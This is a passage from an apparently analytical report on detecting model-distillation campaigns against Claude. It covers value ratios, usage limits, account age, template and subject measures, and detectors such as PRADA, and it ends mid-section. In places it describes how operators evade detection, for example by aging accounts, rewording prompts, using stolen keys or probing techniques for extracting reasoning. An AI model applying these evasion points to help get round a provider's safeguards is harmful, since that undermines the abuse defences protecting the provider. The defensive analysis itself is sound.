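Suppose an account on a $200 plan uses 500 million input tokens and 50 million output tokens of Claude Opus 5.5 in a month. The input is worth 500 × $4 = $2,000 and the output 50 × $20 = $1,000, so the total is $3,000 and *V* is $3,000 / $200 = 15.

That figure assumes every input token costs the full price, which is seldom true of coding agents. Anthropic offers a discount, called prompt caching, on text that its servers have processed recently, such as the earlier conversation that an agent resends at each step. On Opus 5.5, storing text in the cache for five minutes costs $5 per million tokens, and reading it back costs $0.20 per million each time, a twentieth of the normal input price. If 450 million of the input tokens are read from the cache and the other 50 million are stored for the first time, the input is worth $340, which lowers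 the total to $1,340 and *V* to 6.7.

Anthropic also halves the price of requests sent through its Batch API if customers can wait for the results. A company collecting training data often can, so the batch price may better reflect what it saves by using subscriptions. The table shows several ways to value the same tokens. For Opus 5, the model before Opus 5.5, Anthropic charges $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens.

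| Valuation of 500 million input and 50 million output tokens | Value | Ratio to a $200 fee |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1, full price | $11,250 | 56 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, full price | $6,000 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 5, full price | $3,750 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, full price | $3,000 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, batch price | $1,500 | 7.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 90% of input read from the cache | $1,340 | 6.7 |
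| Claude Opus 5.5, batch price and caching | $670 | 3.4 |

If a customer moved from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 and changed nothing else, their full-price ratio would fall by a fifth. A provider would therefore have to revise any fixed cut-off whenever prices change. The fee can vary too. IntuitionLabs (2025) lists Pro at $20 a month, or $17 for customers who pay annually, so the same usage gives annual customers a ratio 18% higher.

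Caching can even reverse the order of two accounts. The next table shows the price of 30 days of tokens at Opus 5.5 rates for the four invented accounts from the discussion of units above, each on a $200 plan. In this example, the developer's agent caches its conversations, half of the grading account's input is a repeated rubric in the cache, and the other two accounts don't use caching.

| Account | Value at full price | Ratio | Ratio with caching |
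|---|---|---|---|
| Person using a chat application | $6 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Developer with four 50-step agent tasks a day | $864 | 4.3 | 0.6 |
| Campaign account collecting long worked solutions | $372 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Campaign account having answers graded | $98 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

At full price, the honest developer's ratio is more than twice that of the account collecting solutions. With the cache discount applied, the collector's ratio is three times the developer's, because nearly all the value of the collector's usage comes from output tokens, which get no cache discount. The discounted ratio is the better signal because it more closely reflects what each customer would have paid on the API. But a ratio of 1.9 is well within the range of ordinary heavy use, and the grading account's ratio is low either way.

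### What Anthropic has disclosed about heavy subscribers

In July 2025, Anthropic announced weekly limits for its Pro and Max plans, which it expected to affect less than 5% of subscribers. The forum post *Claude Code weekly rate limits* reproduces the company's email to subscribers, which said the new limits would start on 28 August and the existing limit that reset every five hours would remain. Anthropic blamed account sharing, the resale of access and customers who ran Claude "24/7 in the background" for straining its capacity.

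In another statement from the same day, which the software developer Simon Willison (2025) quoted on his blog, Anthropic called some of the continuous uses "remarkable" and said it wanted to enable them. It also mentioned one user who had consumed "tens of thousands in model usage on a $200 plan". If that means at least $20,000 in one month, the value ratio was at least 100. Anthropic did not specify the period, the model or how it valued the tokens. Tokens worth $20,000 at Claude Opus 4's prices at the time ($15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens) would cost about $5,300 at Opus 5.5 prices, a ratio of 27.

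PCMag, as quoted in APH Networks' *Anthropic*, reported that some subscribers sold their login details to help cover the cost of premium plans. Anthropic did not link these subscribers to distillation, but their accounts would still have had high ratios of usage to price. The company also never published how many of the heaviest 5% of users were sharing or reselling accounts, so the 5% figure cannot be used to estimate either abuse or honest heavy use.

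Anthropic did not publish the exact limits, so outsiders cannot calculate an allowance ratio. VentureBeat's *Anthropic throttles Claude rate limits, devs call foul* reports only the usage that most subscribers to Max 20x, then the $200 plan, could expect: 240 to 480 hours of Claude Sonnet 4 and 24 to 40 hours of Claude Opus 4 a week. A week has 168 hours, so nobody could use up the Sonnet allowance with one session at a time, and a person working 40 hours would have needed six to twelve sessions in parallel. An account at its Sonnet limit was therefore probably running agents or serving several people, but one busy programmer could have reached the Opus limit in a normal working week.

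### What a limit does to the signal

A usage limit makes very different customers look alike. For example, the limit on a $200 plan might equal $3,000 worth of tokens a month.

| Invented customer | Use without a limit | Recorded use | Value ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst who reviews long documents | $1,000 | $1,000 | 5 |
| Developer whose agents run overnight | $4,000 | $3,000 | 15 |
| Six friends sharing a login | $5,000 | $3,000 | 15 |
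| Campaign account | $20,000 | $3,000 | 15 |

Statisticians call such data censored because the provider knows only that demand was at least $3,000 for the last three customers. If 5% of a plan's 100,000 subscribers were at the limit, 5,000 accounts would have the same ratio.

A limit can also keep every account below the usual statistical cut-offs. If the median value ratio on the plan is 0.5 and the logarithms of the ratios have a MAD of 0.9, an account needs a ratio of about 27 to score 3. If the limit caps the ratio at 15, the highest possible score is 2.5, so a cut-off of 3 would flag no accounts, no matter how many on the plan were part of a campaign.

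The provider can recover some of the lost information by counting how many weeks in a row an account uses its full allowance. A customer who does so in 60% of weeks, with each week independent, has about a 0.2% chance of doing so in all of the next twelve. Real customers' busy weeks tend to cluster, so long runs are more common than this calculation suggests. An account working through a long queue of prompts might use its full allowance every week, but so might an honest company's scheduled agent.

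Refused requests are another clue, because they show how much more an account would have used. They may be little help in detecting a well-organised campaign. The routing systems that Help Net Security describes track quotas, and an operator that knows how much allowance remains has little reason to keep sending requests to an account that has reached its limit. A person whose coding tool stops in the middle of a job is more likely to keep trying.

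A provider may reasonably accept the weaker signal, because under the same limit the campaign in the table would need seven plans, costing $1,400 a month in total, to gather its $20,000 worth of tokens.

### How rules on third-party tools move the baseline

The number of honest customers near the limit also depends on which programs a subscription covers. In April 2026 Anthropic's subscriptions stopped covering third-party "harnesses", programs that run a model as an agent. TechRadar's *Bad news Claude users* (2026) reports that the rule began on 4 April with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and that Anthropic gave affected customers a one-time credit equal to a month's fee. Customers had to pay separately for further use. The Decoder (2026) attributed the decision to a basic conflict between flat fees and agents that run nonstop.

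Reports on the change give rare evidence of how high the ratio can go for legitimate users. In Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead*, a Max subscriber describes using an assistant for coding, document review, file organisation and summaries, which would have cost $25 to $50 a day on metered billing. Over 30 days that is $750 to $1,500, or a value ratio of 3.8 to 7.5 on a $200 plan and 7.5 to 15 on a $100 plan. The Next Web (2026) put the increase in some users' costs at up to 50 times their previous monthly outlay. If that estimate assumes unchanged use, some of these customers had ratios near 50. All of this use can be explained without a distillation campaign, yet a cut-off at 15 would have flagged the heaviest users.

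Moving such customers to metered billing should make the remaining high ratios on subscriptions more suspicious, but the rules did not stay the same. Anthropic next planned to split subscriptions into two pools from 15 June. According to the code editor company Zed, use through third-party tools and Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, would draw on a monthly credit equal to the plan's fee ($20, $100 or $200). Any further use would cost the normal API price, so the value ratio for this kind of automated use could never have exceeded 1.

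Anthropic paused the change on the day it was due to start. Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026) confirms that the SDK and third-party apps still draw on subscription limits, though it does not name OpenClaw. A baseline from May could therefore be out of date by July if customers had gone back to running the same agents on their subscriptions. An analyst would have to record which billing rules applied in each period to avoid mistaking a change in them for the start or end of a campaign.

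On 7 October Anthropic added monthly API credits to its Max, Ultra and Team plans. According to IntuitionLabs, the credits are $100 to $200 a month on Max and up to $500 on Team, where members share them. Customers spend the credits through an API key, separately from their subscription limits. A provider that calculates a value ratio has to decide whether to include API use paid for with credits. If it does, a customer on a $200 plan who spends all of a $200 credit has a ratio of 1 before using any of their subscription limits.

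### Why the ratio fails on metered accounts

On a metered API account the customer pays for each token, so if the provider values usage at the same prices it charges, the value ratio is always 1, whether the account sends ten requests a month or ten million. If the provider instead values usage at full price and divides by the actual bill, the ratio mainly reflects discounts. A customer who sends everything through the half-price Batch API has a ratio of 2, as does one who has negotiated a 50% discount, though neither has done anything unusual.

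The ratio stays at 1 when an API key is stolen, because the owner's bill rises in proportion to the tokens the thief uses, even if both amounts increase a hundredfold.

The allowance ratio can also be calculated for API customers, because Anthropic sets rate limits that vary with a customer's usage tier. It is less informative there than on a subscription, since a business that reaches its limit is paying in full for everything it uses and may simply need a higher tier. Usage per employee can be calculated too, but a ten-person company may serve a million people through an app built on the model. Its spending would then depend on how many customers it has, and the provider could learn very little from the size of its staff.

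## New accounts that reach their limits on the first day

An account's age helps detect distillation on both metered APIs and subscriptions, because both have limits and few new customers need the full amount at once. Most people start by asking a few questions, then use the service for part of their work, and increase their use if the results are good. But an operator replacing a banned account already has a queue of prompts and software running to send them, so the new account can start at full speed.

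Anthropic's February report describes proxy networks that replace each banned account with a new one, but not how quickly the replacements reached their limits. Two cases in Anthropic's September report give some idea of the pace, though neither involved distillation. In May 2026 the company banned the accounts behind a platform that served life-science researchers in unsupported countries. The operator regained access within days, and within weeks was developing the platform through consumer subscriptions registered to new identities. In the other case, the reseller's relay exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days, using an account created shortly beforehand with a randomly generated email address.

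The NSA, CISA and FBI describe the signal in terms of new accounts, as does CyberInsider. Help Net Security instead refers to new *subscriptions* that rapidly reach maximum usage, which would cover many more honest people, because customers often upgrade after running out of their free allowance. Someone who has had a free account for a year, subscribes on Monday and reaches the new limit on Tuesday has a new subscription but not a new account. It makes sense to measure an account's age from sign-up and treat an upgrade as a change to an existing account.

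### Measuring a fast start

The *time to first limit* is the number of hours between sign-up and the first time the account uses up an allowance. Most new accounts have no such time because they have not reached a limit yet. The analyst can still include them by calculating, for any number of hours *h*,

*F*(*h*) = (accounts that reached a limit within *h* hours of sign-up) ÷ (all accounts that signed up at least *h* hours ago).

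If 90 of 10,000 comparable accounts reached a limit within 17 hours, *F*(17) is 0.009, and an account that took 17 hours is among the fastest 0.9%.

The *first-day share* is the amount an account used in its first 24 hours, divided by the most it could have used in that time. The result depends on which limit the analyst means. Suppose a plan allows 100 units every five hours and 1,000 a week. Five such periods can begin within the first day, so the maximum is 500 units. A customer who uses up only one period's allowance on the first afternoon has reached a limit, but has a first-day share of 20%.

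The *slope* measures how fast use grows over the first week. If *u* is the number of exchanges on day *d*, the slope of the straight line that best fits the logarithms is

*b* = Σ (*d* − 4) × ln *u* ÷ 28,

where the sum runs over days 1 to 7. The 4 is the middle day, and 28 is the sum of the squared distances from it. Use grows by a factor of *e*ᵇ a day. An account with an idle day needs a different formula.

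Here are two invented accounts on a plan that allows 1,000 exchanges a day:

| Account | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 | Day 6 | Day 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer who builds up | 10 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 120 | 200 | 320 |
| Replacement account | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The developer has a first-day share of 1% and does not reach the limit all week. Her slope is 0.57, so her use grows by about 78% a day. The replacement account sends one request a minute and reaches the limit after 16 hours and 40 minutes. It has a first-day share of 100% and a slope of zero. The slope means little without the level of use, because a small program that sends five requests every day also has a slope of zero.

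The slope also takes a week to measure. By then the replacement account has collected 7,000 exchanges, compared with 1,000 when it first reached its limit. At this rate, an operator would need about 21,600 accounts to collect the 151 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba if the provider closed each account after a week. Closing each account at the first limit would raise that number to 151,000, but the provider would have only one day of behaviour to judge by.

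### Why age and plan matter

Suppose the median is 8 exchanges for accounts on their first day and 20 for accounts between one and three months old, and both groups have a MAD of 0.9. A first-day account that sends 1,000 exchanges scores 3.6 against other first-day accounts and 2.9 against the older ones. With a cut-off of 3, the provider would flag the account only if it compared it with accounts of the same age.

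The plan matters because a small allowance is easier to use up. A programmer who sends 200 requests on her first day reaches the limit of a plan that allows 200, but uses only a tenth of one that allows 2,000. The sign-up date can matter too, because people who join on the day a new model comes out may have joined just to test it. Other customers who joined that week are a fairer comparison for them than those who joined in a quiet month.

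A campaign that constantly opens accounts can easily distort a peer group this narrow. A baseline of verified customers also suits new accounts less well than older ones, because verified customers may start more slowly than others if verification takes time.

### How usage tiers slow a campaign and hide its demand

Providers of metered APIs publish usage tiers, which raise an account's limits as it gets older and spends more. A hypothetical schedule might allow 200 exchanges a day in the first week, 1,000 until day 30 and 5,000 after that. A campaign account closed after ten days would have collected at most 4,400 exchanges. If the limit had been 5,000 a day from the start, it could have collected 50,000. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would take about 34,300 such accounts with tiers and about 3,000 without.

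The low starting limit also hides demand, as a subscription's limit does. A developer who gives a coding agent four 50-step tasks on her first day sends 200 requests and reaches the limit. A campaign account with 5,000 requests waiting reaches it too. Without the tiers, the developer would have used 4% of the daily allowance, and the campaign account would have used all of it.

Each increase in the limit gives the provider another chance to distinguish a developer's account from one with a long queue of requests. The developer probably sends about as many requests on day 8, after the increase, as on day 7, because her work has not changed. An account with a long queue can go from 200 requests a day to 1,000 immediately. The provider can therefore repeat the first-day measurements whenever an account moves up a tier.

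A general increase works the same way. Engadget's *Anthropic automatically signs out Claude users to protect them from hackers* mentions that Anthropic doubled Claude Code's rate limits for paying users in May. Suppose a plan's limit rises from $3,000 worth of tokens a month to $6,000. A developer whose overnight agents need $4,000 worth would use only that much, while a campaign account that could use $20,000 worth would use the full $6,000.

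A spending requirement slows a campaign less than an age requirement does, because an account that always runs at its limit spends money quickly and may qualify for the next tier sooner than an ordinary customer.

### Checks at sign-up

Identity and payment checks make each replacement account more expensive. Stripe's guide *Free trial abuse* recommends placing a small charge on a new customer's card and cancelling it immediately, which shows whether the card works and can reveal that it is prepaid or underfunded. The guide also recommends verifying phone numbers when a sign-up looks risky, because working phone numbers cost much more in bulk than disposable email addresses.

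These checks have weaknesses. Alibaba's first pool of accounts used virtual cards, which come from legitimate financial institutions. An identity check can confirm that a person exists, but it can't rule out that they signed up last week under another name. Stripe, which sells fraud detection, acknowledges that abuse typically looks identical to legitimate new use at sign-up. It puts fraudulent identities at 2.5% of account verifications worldwide in 2024, more than twice the 2021 rate. That figure covers online services in general, so the rate at an AI provider could be much higher or lower.

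The cost of a check matters more when accounts do not last long. If passing it costs an operator $2 and the account collects 7,000 exchanges before the provider closes it, the check adds about 0.03 cents to each exchange. If the account collects only 200, the check adds 1 cent to each.

Providers can also focus their checks on the routes that operators prefer. Anthropic said in February that it had strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. Students and new companies have little history to show, so stricter checks probably also burden many honest applicants.

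### Restrictions on new API accounts

In September 2026 Anthropic announced a restriction that at first applied only to new API accounts. Claude's API returns an encrypted record of the model's reasoning, called a thinking block, which the customer's software sends back with the next message so that Claude can continue from it. According to Anthropic's support article *Preserved thinking*, new accounts using certain models can no longer change the instructions, tools or messages that came before a thinking block. Anthropic describes these changes as a common technique in illicit distillation.

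Anthropic started with new accounts because that is "where we see the highest concentration of distillation-related abuse". This supports using account age as a signal, but Anthropic gives no rate, so outsiders cannot tell whether one new account in ten is abusive or one in ten thousand. Enforcement also contributes to this concentration. If a provider closes every abusive account within ten days of its creation, it will find abuse only in accounts less than ten days old, however the operators behave.

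Legitimate software can also trigger the restriction, because programs often shorten a long conversation to save space, or insert a reminder and later remove it. Anthropic's developer page, also titled *Preserved thinking*, describes ways to get the same results without changing earlier messages. Developers can also choose to have the affected reasoning dropped instead of receiving an error.

Anthropic defines a new account as one created on or after 31 August 2026, so an account created that September will still count as new in 2028. This gave distillers a reason to prefer accounts created before that date, except for access to Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, where the restriction covers every API account.

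Under another change described in the support article, several recent models, including Fable 5.2, can read a thinking block only for the account that created it or a linked account. Anthropic says this makes it harder for distillers to move harvested transcripts to new accounts after a ban. A replacement account can still work through a list of new prompts, but it cannot resume the old account's conversations with the reasoning intact.

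### Sudden change in an older account

The same measurements work for an older account if the analyst measures from the date of a change instead of from sign-up. The change might be a new payment card, a new network address or the end of a long idle period. The sudden metadata changes that Help Net Security lists are more informative when usage jumps afterward.

An account might use 3% of its allowance for eight months, then connect from a new network and reach its limit five hours later. A programmer who installs a coding agent can produce the same jump in usage, but probably from her usual computer and network. Someone who moves to a new office may change networks without using the model more. The two changes together are more suspicious than either alone, though a company that gives an outside contractor access to its account could also produce both.

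Anthropic reported that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. An account's own history is little help in judging such a shift, because no customer had used the model before its release. The provider has to compare the share of requests the account moved with the share that similar customers moved on the same day.

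Many of those customers would also switch quickly. A software company can often move to a new model by changing one line in a settings file, and when an application lets people choose a model, half of them may choose the newest. If a fifth of API customers moved at least half their requests on release day, MiniMax's behaviour would hardly be unusual, but Anthropic published no such figure for ordinary customers.

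Customers may differ in how much they test a new model before switching to it. A business whose product depends on Claude may want to check that the new model doesn't break anything, which can take weeks. A company collecting training data has fewer users who would be affected by a problem, and a strong reason to collect from the best model available. But hobbyists and researchers can also switch immediately.

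Anthropic also does not say whether half of MiniMax's accounts switched completely or every account moved half its requests. In the first case, each account that switched would have looked like a customer who had changed a setting, and in the second, like a customer comparing the old model with the new one. Anthropic had other evidence against MiniMax, so the episode shows how a known campaign behaved but not whether the switch alone could have revealed it.

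### When the account holder is a victim

Someone who steals an API key gets an account with a real owner, a valid payment method and a normal history, so checks at sign-up do not stop them. In one case from Anthropic's September report, criminals used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

Three weeks of theft is long enough to distort the account's baseline. Suppose a company normally sends 100 requests a day, the logarithms of its daily counts have a MAD of 0.4, and the thief's traffic raises the total to 1,000. The first day of theft scores 3.9. If the provider calculates the median over the previous 30 days, then after 16 days of theft the median is 1,000 and the score is zero. The provider can prevent this by keeping the old baseline until someone has investigated the first alert. If the thief added only 50 requests a day, the first day would score 0.7 and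 the theft would probably escape notice.

The key's owner may be better placed to notice, because they know when their staff were working. In October 2026, cyber agencies from five countries, including CISA, advised organisations to include token use in their security monitoring, according to ExecutiveGov. They said unusual spikes could be a sign of data theft. They also described attacks that use up an organisation's tokens just to lock out its staff or run up its bill, so a spike on a stolen key does not prove distillation either.

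Thieves can also take over existing subscriptions. Engadget reports that malware on customers' computers copied the small files that keep a browser logged in to Claude. Attackers then used the accounts without a password or two-factor code and used up the victims' limits. The security company Palo Alto Networks traced hijacked accounts to transfer stations. An account hijacked for a campaign would suddenly start reaching its limit, even though its owner had done nothing wrong.

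Closing the account would punish the victim. Anthropic instead ended the stolen sessions, removed saved payment cards and refunded extra usage charges it tied to the attacks. It warned that these steps did not remove the malware, which could copy the next login too. For a stolen API key, the equivalent is to cancel the key and issue a new one while leaving the company's account open.

### Honest customers who start at full speed

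The next table describes four kinds of honest customer on the invented plan with 1,000 exchanges a day.

| Customer | First-day share | What happens next | What might explain it to the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company moving its product from another provider | 100% | Use stays high, with a dip each night | A public product that existed before the account |
| Research group running a benchmark | 100% | Seven days at the limit, then almost nothing | A published set of test questions |
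| Hackathon with 80 new accounts | 40% to 100% each | Nearly all are idle by Monday | A public event on the same date |
| Company opening a second account for a finished product | 70% | Use follows the product's traffic | The company's older development account |

The benchmark run is the hardest to distinguish from a replacement account. If the benchmark has 1,400 questions and the researchers run each one five times, they need 7,000 exchanges. At 1,000 a day they finish in a week, with the same usage curve as the replacement account. The provider could wait to see whether the account stops, but by then a campaign account would also have collected 7,000 exchanges.

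A hackathon can resemble a group of replacement accounts. Dozens of people sign up within an hour from one building's network, work through the night and never return. If the organisers hand out a sample program, many of the participants' first requests will also be nearly identical.

The provider can recognise some second accounts by checking whether they belong to an existing customer. Anthropic already links accounts automatically within the same parent organisation on its own platform, Amazon's cloud or Google's. If it used the age of the oldest linked account instead of the new account's, an established company's product account would no longer count as new. The account of a two-person start-up moving from another provider still would.

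Another honest case is a customer whose account the provider banned by mistake. If she opens a new account to continue her work, she is replacing a banned account and already has work queued.

Stripe suggests pausing a trial account for review if, for example, a script uses up 500 API calls in four minutes. But a pause could take a new customer's product offline on its launch day. Keeping the account at its starting limit while the provider asks for more information would do less harm and still prevent an account in a distillation campaign from using more than that limit.

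### Accounts aged before use

The signal is much weaker if an operator leaves accounts unused for a while before starting. After a month, an account would no longer count as a first-day account, and it might qualify for a higher tier if age alone were enough. Alibaba's quick move to its second pool suggests that at least some replacement accounts are ready in advance, though Anthropic does not say how old those accounts were.

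Keeping subscription accounts in reserve costs money. If a campaign uses 3,500 accounts at a time and each lasts a week, it needs 500 new ones a day. Holding each account for 30 days before using it would mean keeping 15,000 idle accounts, which would cost $300,000 a month at $20 each. On a metered API, an idle account adds almost nothing to the bill because it uses no tokens.

If someone leaves new accounts idle to age them, a provider can counter this by counting days of use instead of days since sign-up. An account that sat idle for a month would then still be on its first day when it started sending requests. This would help little against a proxy reseller whose accounts already serve paying customers, because distillation traffic could join an account that had been in normal use for months.

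## The shape of one account's requests

An account has to send the prompts its operator wants answered, no matter how old it is or how few requests it sends. Request shape is the set of measurable features of those prompts and of the conversations around them. A provider can measure most of these features automatically.

| Feature | Measurement | Possible effect of a campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output length | Median tokens in each direction, and the spread around it | Inputs of nearly equal length, because a program fills in a template |
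| Template share | Share of requests in the account's largest group of near-duplicates | Close to 100% |
| Range of subjects | Effective number of subjects, defined below | Very low, or unusually high |
| Hours of activity | Share of requests in each hour of the day | No quiet period |
| Number of turns | Messages per conversation | One question and one answer |
| Follow-up | Share of answers to which a person responds | Close to zero, because nobody is waiting for the answer |

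Coding agents complicate the last two rows because their conversations can run to 50 turns without anyone reading them. The provider therefore has to separate tool results from messages a person typed.

### Finding near-duplicates

A template is a fixed text into which a program inserts a different task each time. Requests built on one template are near-duplicates, meaning that much of their text is the same. For an account with 10,000 requests, software can find them in six steps:

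1. Remove trivial differences by converting each request to lower case, stripping the punctuation and replacing every number with the same symbol.
2. Cut each request into overlapping runs of three words. "Where is my order" gives "where is my" and "is my order".
3. Define the similarity of two requests as *J* = (runs that both contain) ÷ (runs that at least one contains). Identical requests have a *J* of 1.
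4. Give each request a short signature, because comparing every pair in full would take about 50 million comparisons. A hash function turns each run of words into an apparently random number, and the software keeps only the smallest number for each request. Two requests have the same smallest number with probability *J*. Repeating this with 100 hash functions produces a signature of 100 numbers.
5. Split each signature into 25 blocks of four numbers, and compare two requests in full only if at least one block matches. The probability of a match is 1 − (1 − *J*⁴)²⁵.
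6. Join requests whose *J* exceeds a cut-off, such as 0.5, into groups. The template share is the size of the largest group divided by the number of requests.

Suppose a template has 30 fixed words followed by 10 that change. Each request then has 38 runs, and any two requests share the 28 that lie within the fixed words. Their similarity is 28 ÷ (28 + 10 + 10) = 0.58, and step 5 has a 95% chance of selecting the pair.

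The method fails if the changing part of the requests is long. With 200 changing words after 30 fixed ones, *J* falls to 0.07 and the probability of selection to about 0.05%. The provider can instead search for any long passage that recurs in many of an account's requests. It also has to count each agent conversation once, because agents resend the conversation history and their requests would otherwise register as near-duplicates.

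Rewording defeats both methods, because two versions of a sentence may have no run of three words in common. Providers can instead compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes from texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. But requests from unrelated customers who ask about the same thing will also have similar embeddings.

### Measuring the range of subjects

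To measure how widely an account's requests range, the provider sorts them into categories such as coding, law and travel, and calculates the entropy

*H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*,

where *p* is the share of requests in a category and the sum runs over the categories the account uses. The effective number of subjects is exp(*H*), the number of equally common categories that would have the same entropy.

An account that spreads its requests evenly over 20 categories has an effective number of 20. A person whose requests fall into six categories with shares of 40%, 20%, 15%, 10%, 10% and 5% has one of 4.9. If an account sends 97% of its requests to one of the 20 categories and spreads the rest evenly over the other 19, then

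*H* = 0.97 × 0.0305 + 0.03 × 6.451 = 0.223,

and the effective number is about 1.25.

The result depends on how finely the provider divides the subjects. If it split the main category into ten narrower ones and the account covered them evenly, the same requests would have an effective number of 11.7. A campaign to collect coding data needs many different problems within a single skill, so it could easily look narrow under coarse categories and broad under fine ones. The effective number also cannot exceed the number of requests, so the provider should compare accounts with similar request counts.

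### Why a customer-service bot looks much the same

Suppose a furniture shop runs a support bot on its website. Every request begins with the shop's instructions. 96% of the requests fall into a single category and the rest are spread evenly over the other 19, so the bot's effective number of subjects is 1.33. The next table compares the bot with another invented account, which collects long worked solutions.

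| Feature | Support bot | Collecting account |
|---|---|---|
| Template share | 100% | 100% |
| Effective number of subjects | 1.33 | 1.25 |
| Effective number of hours in the day | 20 | 24 |
| Median output | 120 tokens | 3,000 tokens |
| Conversations in which a person follows up | 60% | 0% |
| Requests whose changing part repeats an earlier one | 30% | Under 1% |

The entropy formula also gives the effective number of hours in which an account is active. The shop's bot gets 80% of its traffic in 12 daytime hours and the rest at night, which gives about 20 effective hours. An account that is busy around the clock is therefore hard to distinguish by this measure from a shop with some customers at night.

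The lower half of the table is more useful. The shop's customers ask short questions, respond to the answers and often want to know the same thing, such as when a delivery will arrive. The text inserted into the bot's template comes from hundreds of people, with their own spelling and habits. But a law firm that has a model summarise 10,000 contracts overnight would look like the collecting account on all three features. The provider would have to examine the content to see that the contracts belong to a real business.

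Near-identical questions are common among honest users, but a collector has a reason to remove repeated prompts, because a second copy probably teaches the student little. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, tried to use this difference on a public log of real chat traffic. The test looked for groups of accounts that concentrated on a subject without asking near-identical questions. It caught simulated campaigns in 79% of weeks when they used generated maths questions and in 94% when they used questions written by people. Khilar concluded that the test was detecting unusual concentration on a subject, not generated data.

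Writing style may be a better clue. Khilar had a model rewrite maths problems in the style of real users and trained a classifier to tell the rewrites from real messages. Given one of each, it ranked them correctly 97% to 98% of the time. The rewriting model was small, so the result may not hold for stronger ones. Such a check would also flag a company that tests its own bot with generated questions.

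### What the campaign prompts had in common

Two of the three hallmarks that Anthropic named in February are easy to measure. The effective number of subjects measures concentration, and the template share measures repetition. The shop's bot would look suspicious on both. The third hallmark, content that is valuable for training, is harder to judge because the provider has to decide what a competitor would want its model to learn.

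Anthropic's sample data-analyst prompt shows how difficult that can be. It doesn't mention a company, a product or a particular dataset, whereas a business's own template would probably mention at least one. However, the sample only approximates the prompts Anthropic saw, so the originals may have contained such details.

The work that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek would have produced requests of several shapes. Grading requests get very short replies. If a student model attempts each task several times, they come in sets that differ only in the answer being graded. Companies that use a strong model to check their own chatbot's answers would send very similar requests.

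Other DeepSeek requests included an answer and asked Claude for the reasoning that might have led to it. These requests produce long outputs and probably get no follow-up. A teacher preparing a lesson might send a few of them but is unlikely to send thousands. DeepSeek also had Claude write alternative responses to questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism, which Anthropic believes were meant to train DeepSeek's models to steer conversations away from censored topics. Few businesses need such responses, so even a few requests for them would be informative.

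Anthropic describes the reasoning tasks as diverse. If an account spread them evenly over 20 categories, its effective number of subjects would be 20, about four times that of the person in the earlier example. A provider that flagged only narrow accounts would miss this account, so it makes sense to examine accounts with unusually low or unusually high effective numbers of subjects.

The fixed prompt that Anthropic found in Alibaba's requests appeared as a recurring passage in the input and led to a marked-off section of reasoning before the final answer in the output. The campaign targeted long agentic and software tasks, so the similarity between whole requests may have been low, as in the example with 200 changing words. A search for recurring passages would still have found the prompt. According to Exame (2026), Anthropic used the shared prompt to attribute the accounts' activity to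 a single effort. Anthropic's description of the campaign mentions the prompt but not this use of it.

A campaign can also leave a pattern before it reaches full size. Anthropic describes one developer that sent more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique for obtaining Claude's reasoning. Most failed, and the developer then used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. A provider could look for accounts that follow this sequence, though security researchers with permission to test a model may begin the same way.

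The Chinese dating-app studio mentioned earlier used a template in bulk for a purpose other than distillation. Anthropic found more than 4,700 invented personas in conversation with at least 25,000 people, so the 2.36 million messages averaged at most about 94 per person. The many turns would have been evidence against distillation. They would also have made the fraud look like a popular product, because the studio's instructions read like those of an ordinary companion app and no single exchange revealed the deception.

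Neither of Anthropic's two reports gives detection or false-positive rates for the company's classifiers. The available figures come from academic experiments, the earliest of which studied other kinds of models and accounts.

### PRADA and the distances between queries

*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) introduced one of the first general detectors of model extraction, the older term for copying a model through its answers. It was designed to protect image classifiers, which assign each picture to a class. Extraction attacks then often started with a few real pictures and generated many more by changing them in steps of a fixed size. Juuti and colleagues expected the distances between such pictures to be unnaturally regular.

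PRADA examines one customer's queries in order. For each new picture, it calculates the distance to the nearest stored picture in the same class. To save memory, it stores only pictures that are far enough from those it already has. Once it has more than 100 distances, it removes extreme values and calculates the Shapiro–Wilk statistic *W*, which lies between 0 and 1. A low value means the distances do not follow a normal distribution. PRADA raises an alarm if *W* is below a chosen threshold.

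Juuti and colleagues reported that PRADA detected all previously known attacks without any false positives. On a model for recognising handwritten digits, with a threshold of 0.96, it detected two attacks within 130 queries and another after 5,560. On a model for traffic signs, it needed a threshold of 0.87 to avoid false positives, and it then missed one of the new attacks that Juuti and colleagues had devised. With a threshold of 0.94, it detected all four attacks and had a false-positive rate of 0.1%. That rate excludes a test using series of photographs like those taken from a car approaching a sign, where PRADA raised many false alarms at the same threshold.

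The 0.1% false-alarm rate is per block of 50 queries, not per customer. A customer who sends 6,000 queries produces 120 blocks and would have an 11% chance of at least one false alarm if the blocks were independent.

PRADA depends on the attacker generating artificial queries. *D-ADD* (2025) found PRADA insensitive to an attack that uses real pictures from a different collection, because the distances between real pictures look natural. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) concludes that PRADA works well against large numbers of structured queries but may fail when an attacker imitates normal use.

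Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, tested PRADA on text by measuring distances between embeddings. PRADA raised alarms for 51.6% of honest users and 49.0% of attackers. Its assumption about regular steps hardly applies to many extraction data sets, whose prompts are written by people or by a model that writes fluently.

### Comparing an account with common patterns of behaviour

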